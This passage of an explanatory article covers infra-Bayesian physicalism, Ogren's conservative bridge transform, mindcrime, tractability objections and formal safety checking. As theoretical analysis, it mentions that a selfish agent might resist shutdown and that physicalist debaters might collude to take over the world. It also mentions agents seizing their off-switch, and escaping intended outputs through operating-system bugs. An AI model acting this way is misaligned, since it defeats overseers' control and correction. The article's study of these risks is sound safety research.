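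Designers who want to forbid something other than a computation have to choose a model in which they can define it. In Kosoy's example, the designers of an agent that wants paperclips pick a theory of physics in which paperclips can be defined, and the agent then wants the universe to run computations from that theory that contain many paperclips. The plant's designers could write a model of the town and forbid running that model with gas in the air. Simulating the gassed town would then violate the ban just as much as gassing the real one.

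The number of copies also doesn't matter in the theory. Two servers in separate rooms may seem to run two copies of a program, but Kosoy asked whether a single computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors does too. She saw no clear boundary between the cases, so a physicalist agent considers only whether the universe runs a computation, not how often. Once a forbidden computation has run anywhere, running exactly the same one again therefore adds no loss.

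### The bridge transform in a toy case

The **bridge transform** turns the agent's beliefs about physics and mathematics into beliefs about which computations the universe runs. It uses computational universes, which are lists that give one result for each computation under consideration. Most of these lists contain wrong results, and the agent doesn't know which list is correct.

Suppose the designers have forbidden a detailed simulation of a person in pain, and this simulation is the only computation that matters. Its result is 0 or 1, so there are two computational universes, 0 and 1. The agent has a machine that can run the simulation. If the agent switches the machine on, a lamp turns green when the result is 0 and red when it is 1. If the agent leaves the machine off, the lamp stays dark.

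The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the result. Its beliefs pair each computational universe with a physical state:

- with the machine on, (0, green) or (1, red);
- with the machine off, (0, dark) or (1, dark).

(In the full theory the agent's own choice is the result of another program, so one hypothesis covers both cases. Treating them separately gives the same answers here.)

The transform adds a set α of the computational universes compatible with the physical facts. If α is {0, 1}, nothing physical depends on the result, so the universe doesn't run the simulation. If α is {0} or {1}, the physical facts determine the result, so the universe does run it.

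Write γ for the computational universe that is actually correct. The transform allows a combination of γ, α and a physical state if it passes two tests:

1. γ is a member of α.
2. If γ is replaced by any other member of α, the new γ and the physical state still form a pair that the agent considers possible.

Here are the results for γ = 0. Those for γ = 1 are the mirror image, with red in place of green.

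| Lamp | α | Does it pass? | Does the universe run the simulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | {0, 1} | No, because (1, green) is impossible | – |
| green | {0} | Yes | Yes |
| dark | {0, 1} | Yes, because (1, dark) is possible | No |
| dark | {0} | Yes | Yes |

The general definition applies the second test to contributions. It covers every rule that replaces each computational universe with another or leaves it unchanged. If we apply any such rule, delete the probability of every case in which the new γ falls outside α, and then discard α, the result must belong to the agent's original set of contributions.

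When outcomes are probabilistic, the universe can also run a computation to a degree. Suppose a faulty machine shows the right color 75% of the time and the wrong one 25%. The two possible distributions, one for each color that could be right, overlap by half. It is as if the machine ran the simulation half the time and otherwise picked a color at random with equal odds, so the transform allows a probability of up to 1/2 that the universe doesn't run the simulation.

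This requires the agent to have Knightian uncertainty about the result. If the agent were certain that the result is 0, the pair (1, dark) would be impossible, and the third row of the table would fail. Only α = {0} would be left, so the universe would count as running the simulation even with the machine off. Kosoy says that the transform degenerates in this way for a Bayesian agent, with more or less every program always running.

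### Why the original theory can't forbid a computation

The problem is in the last row of the table, where the lamp is dark and the machine is off, but the transform still allows the possibility that the universe runs the simulation. This combination passes the second test because {0} has no other member to try.

The same reasoning works for any set of beliefs. For any contribution the agent considers possible, we can attach the set α = {γ} to each γ in it. A replacement rule either leaves γ alone or moves it outside its set, in which case its probability disappears. The result is the original contribution or a smaller one, and the theory's sets always include every contribution smaller than one they contain, so the combination passes. Since α has only one member, the universe runs every computation on the list, and the agent has to consider this possible whatever it believes or does.

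Suppose the designers attach a penalty K to the forbidden simulation and cap its upper probability at 0.01.

| Policy | Worst-case penalty | Upper probability that the universe runs the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the machine on | K | 1 |
| Leave it off | K | 1 |

The penalty is the same for both policies, so it doesn't affect the choice, and neither policy meets the ceiling. A larger K could help with masking, which also made the agent ignore a penalty, but it can't help here because Murphy always runs the simulation.

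In general, the agent can never treat running a computation as bad in itself. This is called the **monotonicity principle**. If the agent's loss would rise when the universe ran more computations, the agent would assume the worst case, in which the universe does run them. It therefore behaves as if it had a loss function that never rises when the universe runs more computations.

Kosoy illustrated this with an agent that cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Its loss must be highest when the universe runs its program on neither input and lowest when the universe runs it on both. For such a selfish agent, death is always the worst outcome, which gives it a reason to resist being shut down. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about, and no world can be worse than the absence of any world.

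Kosoy and Appel kept the principle because a finer physical description may reveal computations that a coarser one missed. People can describe the same events in terms of tennis balls, atoms or quantum fields, and Kosoy told Filan that something smaller than quantum fields might encode many suffering humans. An agent that can always imagine a finer description can't be certain that a program isn't running. Kosoy and Appel also wanted the agent's uncertainty to shrink as its description gets finer. If the agent had ruled a computation out, a finer description might force it to add the possibility back, which would increase its uncertainty.

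The principle also undermines some methods of supervising AI systems. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and if one debater's loss is L, the other's is −L. Neither loss may rise when the universe runs more computations, so L can neither rise nor fall, and it can't depend on what the universe runs. Two physicalist debaters therefore can't be true opponents. Kosoy expects each would want the universe to run its own program with the input "I won the debate". Since the universe can run both programs, the debaters would cooperate to take over the world and run them.

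Kosoy's second example uses steep discounting to discourage long-term plans. A physicalist agent with this discounting cares mainly about runs of its own program that take short histories as input. A run late in physical time is as good as an early one, so the agent has a reason to take over the world first and run its program on short histories afterwards. This problem doesn't depend on the monotonicity principle, so removing the principle wouldn't solve it.

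Even so, Kosoy and Appel thought the principle might do little damage in practice. They imagined an AI that has learned a user's loss function and follows the nearest monotonic version of it. Such an AI would usually have better uses for its resources than creating suffering. It would choose wrongly if the only options were the destruction of everything and something worse. It might also go wrong if it made a separate world for each of two users, since one user's world might contain things the other considers atrocities.

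Matolcsi strongly opposed this line of reasoning. The reasoning doesn't help designers who want a prohibition, because the AI would avoid the forbidden computation only while it had a better use for the same resources.

### Torture and ice cream

In 2023 Matolcsi argued that an infra-Bayesian agent can run into the problem even without physicalism, given one extra assumption: that the badness of torturing n perfect copies of a person in exactly the same way grows more slowly than n. Matolcsi found the assumption plausible partly because simulating torture on a computer that checks each step by doing it twice doesn't seem twice as bad as simulating it on an ordinary one.

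Suppose the agent can create a person and torture him for a hundred years, and in return a child gets an ice cream. The agent assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed, including the insides of quarks. It therefore assumes that quarks already contain a vast number of copies of this torture, so one more makes almost no difference. It doesn't assume hidden copies of the child enjoying the ice cream, because those would be good, so the ice cream still matters and the agent accepts the offer.

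Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Let a single torture be as bad as the loss of a million ice creams, and let the badness of n copies be √n times that. If a trillion copies already exist, one more adds

1,000,000 × (√(10¹² + 1) − √10¹²) ≈ 0.5

so the torture costs half an ice cream and brings in a whole one. If badness grew in proportion to n, the extra torture would still cost a million ice creams, and the agent would refuse.

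Matolcsi mentioned a possible patch in which the loss grows in proportion to the number of copies, though physicalism would need reworking to allow it. The patch also conflicts with the learning theorems, which require the loss to stay between 0 and 1. If Murphy may assume any number of copies, a proportional loss would eventually exceed 1. Under a bounded loss, the harm from each additional copy must shrink towards zero.

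An ordinary Bayesian might also believe that the universe is huge and contains many copies of everything. But it has no reason to expect more copies of the torture than of the ice cream, so it can still prefer to avoid the torture. Matolcsi thought this difference pointed to a serious weakness in infra-Bayesianism as a whole.

Kosoy replied that the argument works only if Knightian uncertainty is broad enough to allow anything to be simulated somewhere. Physicalism assumes such broad uncertainty because it makes hypotheses behave well when the agent refines its description of physics. She conjectures that this matters for learning, but nobody knows whether it is necessary. She also mentioned other approaches that might explain or avoid the principle, including a design she calls transcartesian agents.

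Her first reply has force against the general version of the argument, because an ordinary infra-Bayesian agent averages over laws. Suppose a law with weight 0.1 rules out hidden copies, while the others allow any number of them. The torture then adds almost nothing to the score under the other laws but counts in full under the first, so the average rises by the equivalent of 100,000 ice creams and the agent refuses the offer. Matolcsi's conclusion follows only if nearly all the weight is on laws that permit hidden copies. In the original physicalism, every hypothesis goes through the bridge transform and so permits hidden copies.

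The weight of 0.1 has to come from the prior, though, because an agent can learn from experience that the chair in front of it stays intact but not what happens inside the chair's quarks. Setting a separate ceiling for each law would again rule out every policy, because some laws permit hidden copies.

### Ogren's repair

The fix is to assume that the universe runs a computation only if the agent's beliefs contain a reason why it must. Ogren calls the result the conservative bridge transform. It takes the possibilities that the original transform allows and removes some of them.

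To decide which ones to remove, it uses the information order. One contribution is higher in this order than another if the second can be turned into the first by moving probability to larger sets α, without changing γ or the physical state, and perhaps adding some probability. Larger sets mean that the physical facts reveal less about the results, so the universe runs less. The construction has three steps:

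1. Keep only the maximal contributions, meaning those with nothing higher in the order.
2. Apply every replacement rule to these, as in the original transform's second test, and add the results.
3. Add all weighted averages, limits and smaller contributions, so that the collection has the form the theory requires.

With the machine off and γ = 0, the original transform allowed both {0} and {0, 1}. The first step keeps only the larger set, {0, 1}. For γ = 1, {0, 1} likewise replaces {1}. The replacement rules then turn one of these combinations into the other, and the third step doesn't restore the smaller sets. So the universe doesn't run the simulation. With the machine on, there is no larger set to choose, so the universe still runs it.

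| Machine | Upper probability, original transform | Upper probability, conservative transform | Worst-case penalty, conservative transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 1 | 1 | K |
| On, with the faulty lamp | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5K |
| Off | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty now gives the agent a reason to leave the machine off, and a ceiling of 0.01 permits that policy and excludes the other two. A loss function can also assign opposite values to two debaters. For a selfish agent with several copies, designers are no longer limited to loss functions that depend only on the best-off copy.

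Ogren proved that the conservative transform always gives a consistent hypothesis about which computations the universe runs, and that it can produce every such hypothesis, including those under which certain programs don't run. Applying the transform again, with the first result in place of the physics, gives the same result. Hypotheses remain consistent when the agent mixes them by probability, intersects them, or takes the smallest convex set containing two of them. Ogren considers these properties unsurprising and only weak evidence that the definition is natural. The proofs cover finite sets of computational and physical universes, but he expects them to generalize.

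### Avoiding a simulation that would itself do harm

An agent that dislikes certain computations has to avoid running them in its own reasoning. For example, the most accurate way to predict how a person would react to something terrible may be to simulate the person in detail, which could amount to doing the terrible thing to someone. People who work on AI safety call this mindcrime.

Ogren's example is a straight man who dislikes getting wet. He can tell that he wouldn't enjoy being kissed by a man in a thunderstorm. Computing his full reaction is necessary only to find out exactly how it would be unpleasant. An agent can likewise use rules of thumb to narrow down the possible results and stop before it simulates the experience.

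For example, the plant's agent wants to know what would happen to a certain resident if gas escaped, and there are three computational universes, one for each possible result: "unharmed", "coughs" and "faints". Medical records rule out "unharmed", which leaves α = {coughs, faints}. The universe has then partly run the computation, and this partial knowledge is enough for the agent to keep the valves shut. A full simulation would reduce α to a single result, so if the designers attach the loss to full runs, the agent has a reason not to start one.

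The designers have to decide how much narrowing of the possible results to allow, and they have to define those results carefully, because anything that determines the result counts as running the computation. Arranging 63 objects in a grid of seven by nine counts as computing 7 × 9. If the only possible results of simulating a life were "happy" and "unhappy", a reliable shortcut to the answer would count as running the whole simulation. If the result were as detailed as the person's exact reactions, the shortcut would determine only a small part of it.

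Some precautions are themselves partial violations. Suppose a machine will simulate a person only if that person would have consented to it. Whether the machine starts then depends on the person's answer, so something must already have computed that answer. Ogren proved more generally that if the universe runs one computation exactly when a second has a certain result, the physical facts must settle whether the second has that result. When the second has only two possible results, the universe has run it completely.

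Ogren also warns that fear of mindcrime may stop an agent from learning. He suggests that the agent could be made indifferent to mindcrime on a single trusted computer. That would help it learn, but the prohibition would no longer protect anyone simulated on that computer.

### When ignorance looks like innocence

Kosoy and Appel considered keeping only the maximal contributions in 2021. They put the idea aside because it breaks the rule that better information should never add possibilities, and they expected this to interfere with learning. Ogren shows that the conservative transform does break the rule, using an example much like the dark lamp. If the agent knows nothing about the result, the transform rules out the universe running the program. If the agent then becomes certain that the result is 0, the universe must be running the program, a possibility the transform had excluded.

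A prohibition on running a simulation gives an agent that is certain of the result no reason to leave the machine off. The universe counts as running the simulation whether or not the machine is on, and running it twice is no worse than running it once.

Ignorance about physics can be more dangerous. Suppose the machine is on and works perfectly, but the agent doesn't know whether the lamp is wired to show green for 0 and red for 1, or the reverse. If the agent's description of physics includes only the lamp's color, it considers all four pairs (0, green), (1, red), (0, red) and (1, green) possible. Both results are then compatible with either color, so α = {0, 1} passes the tests and the conservative transform keeps nothing smaller. The agent concludes that the universe doesn't run the simulation, although it does under either wiring.

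Including the wiring in the description of physics corrects this. Each combination of color and wiring is compatible with only one result, so the universe must be running the simulation.

| Description of physics, with the machine on | Original transform | Conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| Color only, wiring unknown | May or may not run it | Does not run it |
| Color and wiring | Runs it | Runs it |

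Under the coarse description, the upper probability of a violation is 0 and the agent can switch the machine on without penalty, even though worst-case reasoning is meant to protect against this kind of ignorance. The original transform still allows for a violation here, but it does so under every policy, so it can't guide the agent. Designers who use the conservative transform need a description of physics detailed enough to show how the forbidden computation would leave traces.

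The agent may not be able to learn that description from experience. Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle is still partly right about learning in the new framework. An agent can learn that a program is running by finding something physical that depends on the program's result, but it can't learn with confidence that a program isn't running, because the dependence may be in details it hasn't examined. Its belief that nobody is running the forbidden simulation therefore depends largely on its prior.

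No one has yet developed a learning theory for these agents that would show how much this matters. In 2022 Kosoy told Filan that she and Appel had proved no bounds on a physicalist agent's loss, though she expected that simple ones could be proved. If an experiment reveals which universe the agent is in and has almost no effect on its loss, the agent should do about as well as if it had known from the start. There may be no such experiment for a forbidden computation, because finding out the computation's result counts as running it.

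Ogren calls the lack of a learning theory the biggest gap in physicalism and puts defining regret for physicalist agents at the top of his list of open problems. He also wants natural conditions that only one bridge transform satisfies, which would either confirm the conservative version or lead to a better one. Kosoy has sketched a definition of learning in which the agent learns about mathematics but uses its prior about physics only for planning, because traps make it impossible in general to learn which physical universe it inhabits.

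## Objections to the theory's tractability and relevance

Physicalism's missing learning theory is one of many gaps, and some critics doubt that filling them all would make AI safer. One objection is that no real computer could run an infra-Bayesian agent. Another is that the AI systems people build work so differently that theorems about infra-Bayesian agents won't apply to them. If either objection is correct, the plant's designers would have proofs about an agent they can't use.

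### How much experience an agent needs

An agent can be impractical because it needs too much experience or too much computation. Most of the regret bounds described earlier concern only experience and place no limit on computation between rounds.

Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), which sets out the wider research programme behind infra-Bayesianism, gives an example in which experience is the bottleneck. An agent has to type a password of n binary digits into a terminal and gets a reward only when the whole password is right. If the password is wrong, the agent has to start again without learning which digits were wrong.

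This environment has no traps, and a few fixed rules plus the n binary digits describe it completely. But the agent can only guess the password, and extra computing power doesn't help. With 40 digits there are about 1.1 trillion possible passwords, so the agent needs about 550 billion attempts on average, or 22 trillion keystrokes.

The example rules out a natural kind of regret bound, one that guarantees an agent can quickly learn any environment with a short description. Kosoy suggests treating the rules of the terminal as structure that an intelligent agent should learn, and the digits as random detail that no method could infer. A fair bound would then compare the agent with one that knows the rules but not the digits. In 2023 this was a proposal, and no theorem had been proved for it.

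A prohibition can run into the same problem. Suppose one unknown combination of 40 open or closed valves vents gas over a town. Years of safe operation rule out only the combinations the agent has tried. The designers have to tell the agent which combination is dangerous, or restrict it to combinations already known to be safe.

### How much computation it needs

Computation is easiest with a single law under which Murphy chooses separately for each state and action, as in the plant law. In 2005 Iyengar, and independently Nilim and El Ghaoui, showed that ordinary dynamic programming still works in this case if the agent adds one step to it. For each state s, the agent solves

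V(s) = the minimum, over actions a, of (1 − γ) ℓ(s, a) + γ × W(s, a)

where V(s) is the lowest worst-case loss it can achieve from s onwards and ℓ(s, a) is the loss at the current step. The extra step is W(s, a), the highest expected value of V at the next state under any distribution in T(s, a). If simple inequalities define T(s, a), such as "the chance of venting is at most 0.002", a computer can find this maximum quickly.

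Suppose that venting is permanent and costs 1 at every later step, while each check costs 0.01. V(vented) is then 1. With γ = 0.99, an agent that always checks has a loss of 0.01. An agent that always skips has a loss x that satisfies

x = 0.99 × (0.002 × 1 + 0.998x)

which gives x ≈ 0.165, so the agent checks. With γ = 0.5 the same calculation gives about 0.002 for skipping, and the more short-sighted agent skips.

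The calculation becomes hard when a hidden fact connects several states. Suppose the plant has many valves, each in a fixed but unknown condition that affects what happens in many states. Murphy has to choose one combination of conditions and keep to it, so the agent can't work out Murphy's best choice one state at a time. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that worst-case planning is NP-hard in general when the uncertainty isn't independent across states.

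Designers can recover the easy version by using the rectangular hull, which lets Murphy choose again in every state. Any upper bound on loss that the agent calculates is still valid, but it may be much too high, as it was for Ellsberg's urn.

An agent with several laws also has to consider what each action would reveal about which law is true. An ordinary Bayesian has this problem too. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that when there are traps, even approximating the best Bayesian policy is NP-hard, even with only a few small, deterministic hypotheses. If the agent can't observe the state directly, finding a nearly optimal policy is PSPACE-hard, even in environments that are easy to simulate. Most computer scientists think this is worse than NP-hard. Since every Bayesian problem is also an infra-Bayesian one, exactly optimal infra-Bayesian policies are usually infeasible to compute.

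Steven Byrnes, another AI alignment researcher, worried that infra-Bayesianism might be computationally intractable in practice in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* (2021), a friendly critique that includes Kosoy's replies. He leaned towards an approach modelled on prediction markets, where a trader bets only on questions they know something about and, like a law, leaves everything else open. Kosoy replied that she saw no reason to think her approach less tractable than the market, and that it already had tractable algorithms in some simple cases. She also said that the market only makes forecasts, whereas infra-Bayesianism was designed for agents that act.

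The two approaches have since moved closer together, because Appel and Kosoy's estimator, which guides an agent's actions, is itself a betting market.

A more general reply to the hardness results is that an agent doesn't need the exactly optimal policy, because low regret is enough for the guarantees. A learner can sometimes achieve low regret with little computation. Kosoy and Pathak's learner for linear bandits does this, but it doesn't cover a plant, because a plant has states.

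### The search for a language of laws

Even the easy form of dynamic programming has to go through every state. A plant with 100 valves, each new, scuffed or worn, has 3¹⁰⁰ states, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, which is too many for any computer to list or any agent to visit.

People cope with such plants because the plants have structure. Most valves affect only their neighbours, for instance, and an hour's work breaks down into smaller jobs. Kosoy wants a language for hypotheses that captures structure of this kind, which she calls "frugal". The language has to meet four requirements:

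- simpler descriptions get a higher prior weight;
- the language is rich enough to describe realistic worlds;
- an agent can find a nearly optimal policy for any description in a feasible amount of time;
- if there are no traps, a feasible learner has a good regret bound.

Computer programs meet the first two requirements. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, uses programs as its hypotheses. But a program can run for any length of time or never stop, so AIXI is impossible to compute. Limiting the programs' running time usually gives an agent that a computer could run in principle but not in practice.

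*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes three candidate languages. The first, compositional polytope-MDPs, builds large environments out of small ones by combining parts that don't affect each other and by arranging tasks in a hierarchy, where one step at a higher level ("refill the tank") stands for a whole task at a lower level. An agent can compute the best policy in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the description. A hundred independent valves then need about a hundred short descriptions instead of a table with 3¹⁰⁰ rows. But in a real plant, closing one valve raises the pressure on others, so the valves are not independent. In 2023 the language also lacked regret bounds and an infra-Bayesian version.

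The second candidate, string machines, builds automata from diagrams of boxes and wires. One version can describe any computer program, so the difficulty is restricting it enough to keep computations feasible. Ali Cataltepe, whom Kosoy mentored, later found a way to account for running time in these diagrams.

The third is infra-Bayesian logic, in which a designer would write a law as a logical formula. A predicate such as "is worn" would correspond to a generalized credal set, rather than to the set of worn things as in ordinary logic. This suits laws well, because the main part of a law is the credal set of next states for each state and action.

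Nobody has fully defined what the formulas mean in the higher-order version of the logic, in which formulas can also refer to predicates, because of technical difficulties. A project on the logic, written up in July 2023, didn't produce a working definition. A simpler, first-order version has a full definition but seems less natural for describing an agent's environment. There were hints that the simplest version might be easier to compute with than ordinary propositional logic, but nobody had confirmed them.

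In a later note that looked ahead to 2025, Kosoy wrote that finding a frugal language was "still very much open" as a problem, although she had some preliminary results. A prohibition needs such a language as much as the agent's planning does. The designers have to express the forbidden event in it, and the agent has to be able to compute the event's upper probability to tell which policies keep that probability within a ceiling.

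Experiments so far have been too small to need a language that saves computation. The learner that Aryal and colleagues built in 2026 chose between two levers or two boxes, and the experimenters supplied its sets of possibilities. At that scale, a program can compute every worst case directly. The tests show that the decision rule can be implemented, but they don't measure how the computation grows with the size of the world.

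### Do trained networks resemble these agents?

Most advanced AI systems are neural networks, and nobody programs a network with a list of laws and a prior. Byrnes pointed out that only a small fraction of reinforcement learning algorithms do anything like Bayesian reasoning. His example of one that doesn't was deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate the value of each action.

Kosoy answered that she uses regret bounds to judge an algorithm from the outside and makes no strong claim about what happens inside it. Simple Q-learning, which stores its estimates in a table, meets such a bound. People can prove little about the version that uses a neural network, because they understand deep learning poorly.

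In the comments she went further, claiming that for any algorithm that deserves to be called reinforcement learning, the regret averaged over some natural prior must vanish as γ approaches 1. She thinks this is true of deep learning too, although researchers can't yet describe the right prior or the rate. As a lead, she cited work by Allen-Zhu and colleagues on what three-layer networks can learn.

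This claim depends mostly on the word "natural". For any policy, someone could contrive a prior under which it is optimal, such as one that is certain that the slightest departure from the policy leads to hell. The claim therefore conveys little information until somebody describes the prior. Designers who want to enforce a prohibition need that description, because low average regret guarantees very little under a law to which the prior gives a tiny weight.

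*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests that transformers may already be learning with something like the frugal prior. If so, a good theory of deep learning would be another way to find that prior. Kosoy gives work on such a theory low priority because many academics already do it, and because a breakthrough might help people build more powerful AI before anyone knows how to make it safe.

Such a theory is far from complete. The alignment research agenda of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists some of the gaps. For example, training usually estimates each improvement from a small random batch of data, and researchers don't know whether the resulting noise is essential for exploration or just a by-product of saving computation. They also don't know why certain batch sizes and learning rates work better than others. The institute wants either an explanation of these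 puzzles or good reason to think they don't matter. Until it has one or the other, the idea that trained networks approximate infra-Bayesian agents is a conjecture about systems whose ordinary training is only partly understood.

David Matolcsi's *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* (2023) discusses the related question of whether a sufficiently powerful agent must be infra-Bayesian. The traditional argument for expected utility is that an agent that violates it will make choices that are bad by its own standards, so strong optimization should remove the violations. Infra-Bayesianism is meant to be a better alternative that such optimization could lead to. Kosoy guessed that powerful agents would be infra-Bayesian.

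Matolcsi found it easy to imagine that the first AIs able to end the world would not be very coherent, because nobody would have optimized them enough. He also noted that real agents could only approximate the ideal. Kosoy guessed that the theory would still give useful insights into such agents.

That may be true of their general behaviour, but approximating a prohibition is risky. A network that comes very close to the ideal on average may still vent gas occasionally, as may an agent with low average regret.

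In other writings from the same year, Matolcsi criticized the monotonicity principle and the theory's weak guarantees, which allow an agent to touch a hot stove after unexplained good luck. Ogren's repair at least partly answers the first criticism. The second is more damaging because, as *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* points out, better guarantees in general environments were the main motivation for developing the theory.

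Kosoy's broader argument for relevance doesn't depend on how networks work. If people don't understand some aspect of intelligent agency, an AI that lacks it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs, and an AI that has it is probably misaligned, because few possible behaviours are good and its designers don't know what they have built. On this view, every basic question about agency matters, including how an agent can learn when none of its hypotheses is true.

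The argument is about AI powerful enough to protect humanity. An AI that only has to run a chemical plant might safely lack some of these aspects. The argument also doesn't show that infra-Bayesianism correctly answers the questions it addresses. Kosoy has conjectured that a set of natural axioms singles out the worst-case rule, and a proof would strengthen her case considerably.

### Can a regret bound rule out dangerous behaviour?

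Byrnes disagreed more deeply with how Kosoy hopes to use regret bounds. People who work on AI risk worry about specific failures, such as an AI tampering with the source of its rewards or preventing its operators from switching it off. Kosoy's approach deals with these failures indirectly. The designers choose an objective on which an AI that seized its off-switch would do badly, then prove that their AI does well on that objective, which implies that it won't seize the switch.

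Byrnes couldn't find a particular flaw in this reasoning, but he thought it too easy. Whenever he considered an algorithm that could plausibly reach human-level intelligence, it seemed very hard to make it accept being switched off. He suspected that the difficulty was still hidden somewhere in the indirect argument.

Kosoy replied with an analogy to cryptography. A proof that a protocol is secure covers all attacks without listing them, as long as certain mathematical assumptions hold. She added that producing such a proof takes a lot of hard work and leaves assumptions that nobody knows how to prove.

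The analogy answers the charge that the argument is too easy, but Byrnes also had a more specific objection. Suppose a certain kind of AI performs badly whenever it revises its basic concepts, unless it has a special mechanism for carrying its goals over to the new ones. Then no general proof can show that AIs of this kind have low regret, because those without the mechanism don't. Any correct proof has to mention the mechanism, so somebody has to solve the problem of changing concepts before a regret bound can confirm the solution.

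Byrnes expected this because a capable AI has to do more than adjust the weights on a fixed list of hypotheses. To help someone who invents microscopes, it has to come up with useful new concepts. It might notice that lenses are related to an abstract branch of geometry and decide to study it. It would have to set itself subgoals, try different lines of thought and learn which ones work. Byrnes calls this reinforcement learning on thoughts. He considers it necessary but also dangerous, because an AI that is trying to understand something has a reason to avoid being switched off before it succeeds.

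Kosoy agreed that a capable AI must learn in this way, and said she was trying to formalize it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls the result a metacognitive agent. Besides acting on the world, it can run programs and observe their output, which lets it learn about computations by experiment. Running a program usually does no permanent harm, so the agent can learn most facts about computation without meeting traps. An exception is a program that exploits a flaw in the hardware. Kosoy has since called this framework increasingly important, but noted that it still lacks an in-depth analysis.

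She disagreed that a list of weighted hypotheses is free of such dangers. A hypothesis may describe a world containing a hostile agent that shapes the hypothesis's predictions for its own ends. Such a hypothesis could predict the plant's gauges perfectly for years, gain most of the weight, and then predict that opening the wrong valve is harmless. Worst-case reasoning protects the infra-Bayesian agent only if some other law with enough weight allows for the danger.

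A regret bound covers only what the AI sends through its intended output, such as commands to the plant. It doesn't cover an AI that exploits a bug in its operating system to send messages over the internet. Kosoy has suggested running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. In principle this would block such unintended outputs, but it is extremely inefficient. Without some such barrier, an agent with no "skip" in its list of actions could still skip the check in another way.

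### Who supplies the loss?

All these proofs assume an already defined loss. In the plant examples, the designers define it and decide what counts as venting. This is hard even for gas, and much harder for an AI that is supposed to help with anything its user might want.

Kosoy has proposed two ways of getting the definition from the user. The first relies on what she calls the Hippocratic principle, which requires that, by the user's own beliefs, the AI not make things worse in expectation than if the user carried on alone. Byrnes explains one algorithm for this, in which the AI and the user share a keyboard and at each step the AI either acts or lets the user act. The user regularly reports how likely success and failure seem over the next hour, the next day and so on. From these reports and from watching the user work, the AI learns to predict what the user would do and how the user would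 feel about it later.

The AI then improves on the user in a limited way. For example, it might draw five samples of what the user could do in the next hour and choose the one it predicts will leave the user most optimistic. If the user's own conduct has at most a 1% chance of leading to disaster in that hour, the AI's choice has at most a 5% chance, even if the AI systematically mistakes disasters for successes. The AI takes over only when it calculates that the likely improvement outweighs this extra risk.

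The user doesn't have to define disaster in advance. But this protects less well than a prohibition, because it allows the risk of disaster to rise if the chance of success rises enough to compensate. It also relies on the user to judge the risks accurately, and if the user underestimates the chance of venting, the AI will too.

Kosoy's second and more ambitious proposal is Physicalist Superimitation, since renamed Computational Superimitation. The AI would use infra-Bayesian physicalism to find the agents in each universe it considers possible and work out which one is the user. It would then infer the user's utility function and choose the policy that maximizes it on average.

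Inferring a utility function from behaviour is difficult because one can always claim that a person's only goal is to do exactly what they do, which makes them a perfect optimizer. Armstrong and Mindermann used this kind of reasoning to argue that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine what somebody values. Kosoy answers with a measure of agency that scores a utility function higher for explaining the behaviour well and lower for being complicated. A function that simply lists everything the person does is as complicated as the behaviour itself, so the penalty for complexity cancels the benefit of its perfect fit.

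This measure is unfinished too. Kosoy's conjecture about when it singles out one utility function turned out to be false as stated, although other versions may be true. Kosoy added in the comments that the measure is only a toy model, because it ignores how long computations take, and that a realistic one should use the frugal prior. A practical definition of what the user values therefore depends on the same unsolved problem as practical planning.

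Even a perfect version would not create prohibitions, because the AI would treat an act as forbidden only if the user's values ruled it out whatever the benefit. If the plant's owner would accept a small risk to the town in return for a large profit, so would the AI. Kosoy doesn't aim for an AI that always accepts correction, either. She considers that property unnatural, hard to formalize and therefore hard to build, though she thinks weaker versions such as the Hippocratic principle may be feasible. Anyone who wants to protect the town from the owner would still have to write the prohibition and ensure it overrides the values the AI infers.

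### Can the theory arrive in time?

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is fairly optimistic that the programme will lead to a solution, but much less sure that it will do so in time.

Under the plan, researchers would first solve most of the basic problems about agents, including limited computation, traps and false hypotheses. They would also turn Physicalist Superimitation from an informal idea into a rigorous toy model, and then gradually make its assumptions realistic. The first realistic version might be usable only if all other work on AI capabilities stopped and its builders had a hundred years. Researchers would then have to improve that version further and build it. In 2023 the proposal was still informal.

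The newer regret bounds, Ogren's repair and the feasible learner have all appeared since then. They are solid results, but they belong to the first stage or to the background of the second. Nobody has found the frugal language that several later steps require.

Kosoy attributes the programme's slow pace to a shortage of people. She says it has more well-defined open problems than competent researchers, and that many of the problems can be tackled in parallel.

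AI systems might supply some of the missing labour. One mathematically minded reviewer of Kosoy's article said people like to talk about automating alignment research but rarely ask what the automated researchers should work on. Kosoy's list of problems might be an answer. Another reviewer thought theoretical work on idealized agents was overrated compared with plans that rely on automation.

GPT-6 Astra's contribution to Kosoy and Pathak's paper is already a small example of such help. The researchers had defined the learning problem beforehand and knew what a better answer would look like. Much of the work in the search for a frugal language, however, is finding the right definition. An AI that produces proofs quickly would help less with that, and people would still have to judge whether the definition fits the real world.

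### Checking an AI against a set of models

People can use these ideas without building an infra-Bayesian agent. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known online as davidad, has proposed that people write a formal model of the relevant part of the world, with help from AI, and state precisely which outcomes are unacceptable. An AI would then have to show that its policy avoids those outcomes in the model before anyone let it act. Since nobody knows the exact probabilities, the plan uses sets of models to represent the uncertainty, and the policy has to be acceptable under all of them. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page lists a detailed April 2023 explanation of the plan among the writings related to the theory.

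The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up this approach in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million research programme that it set up with Dalrymple as director.

In the terms used here, the checker calculates an upper probability of violation and compares it with a ceiling. Suppose an AI proposes to skip the valve check once a week for a year, and the plant law allows a chance of venting of up to 0.002 each time. The upper probability of venting is

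1 − 0.998⁵² ≈ 0.099

so the policy meets a ceiling of 0.1. With 53 skipped checks the figure rises to 0.101, and the checker rejects the policy.

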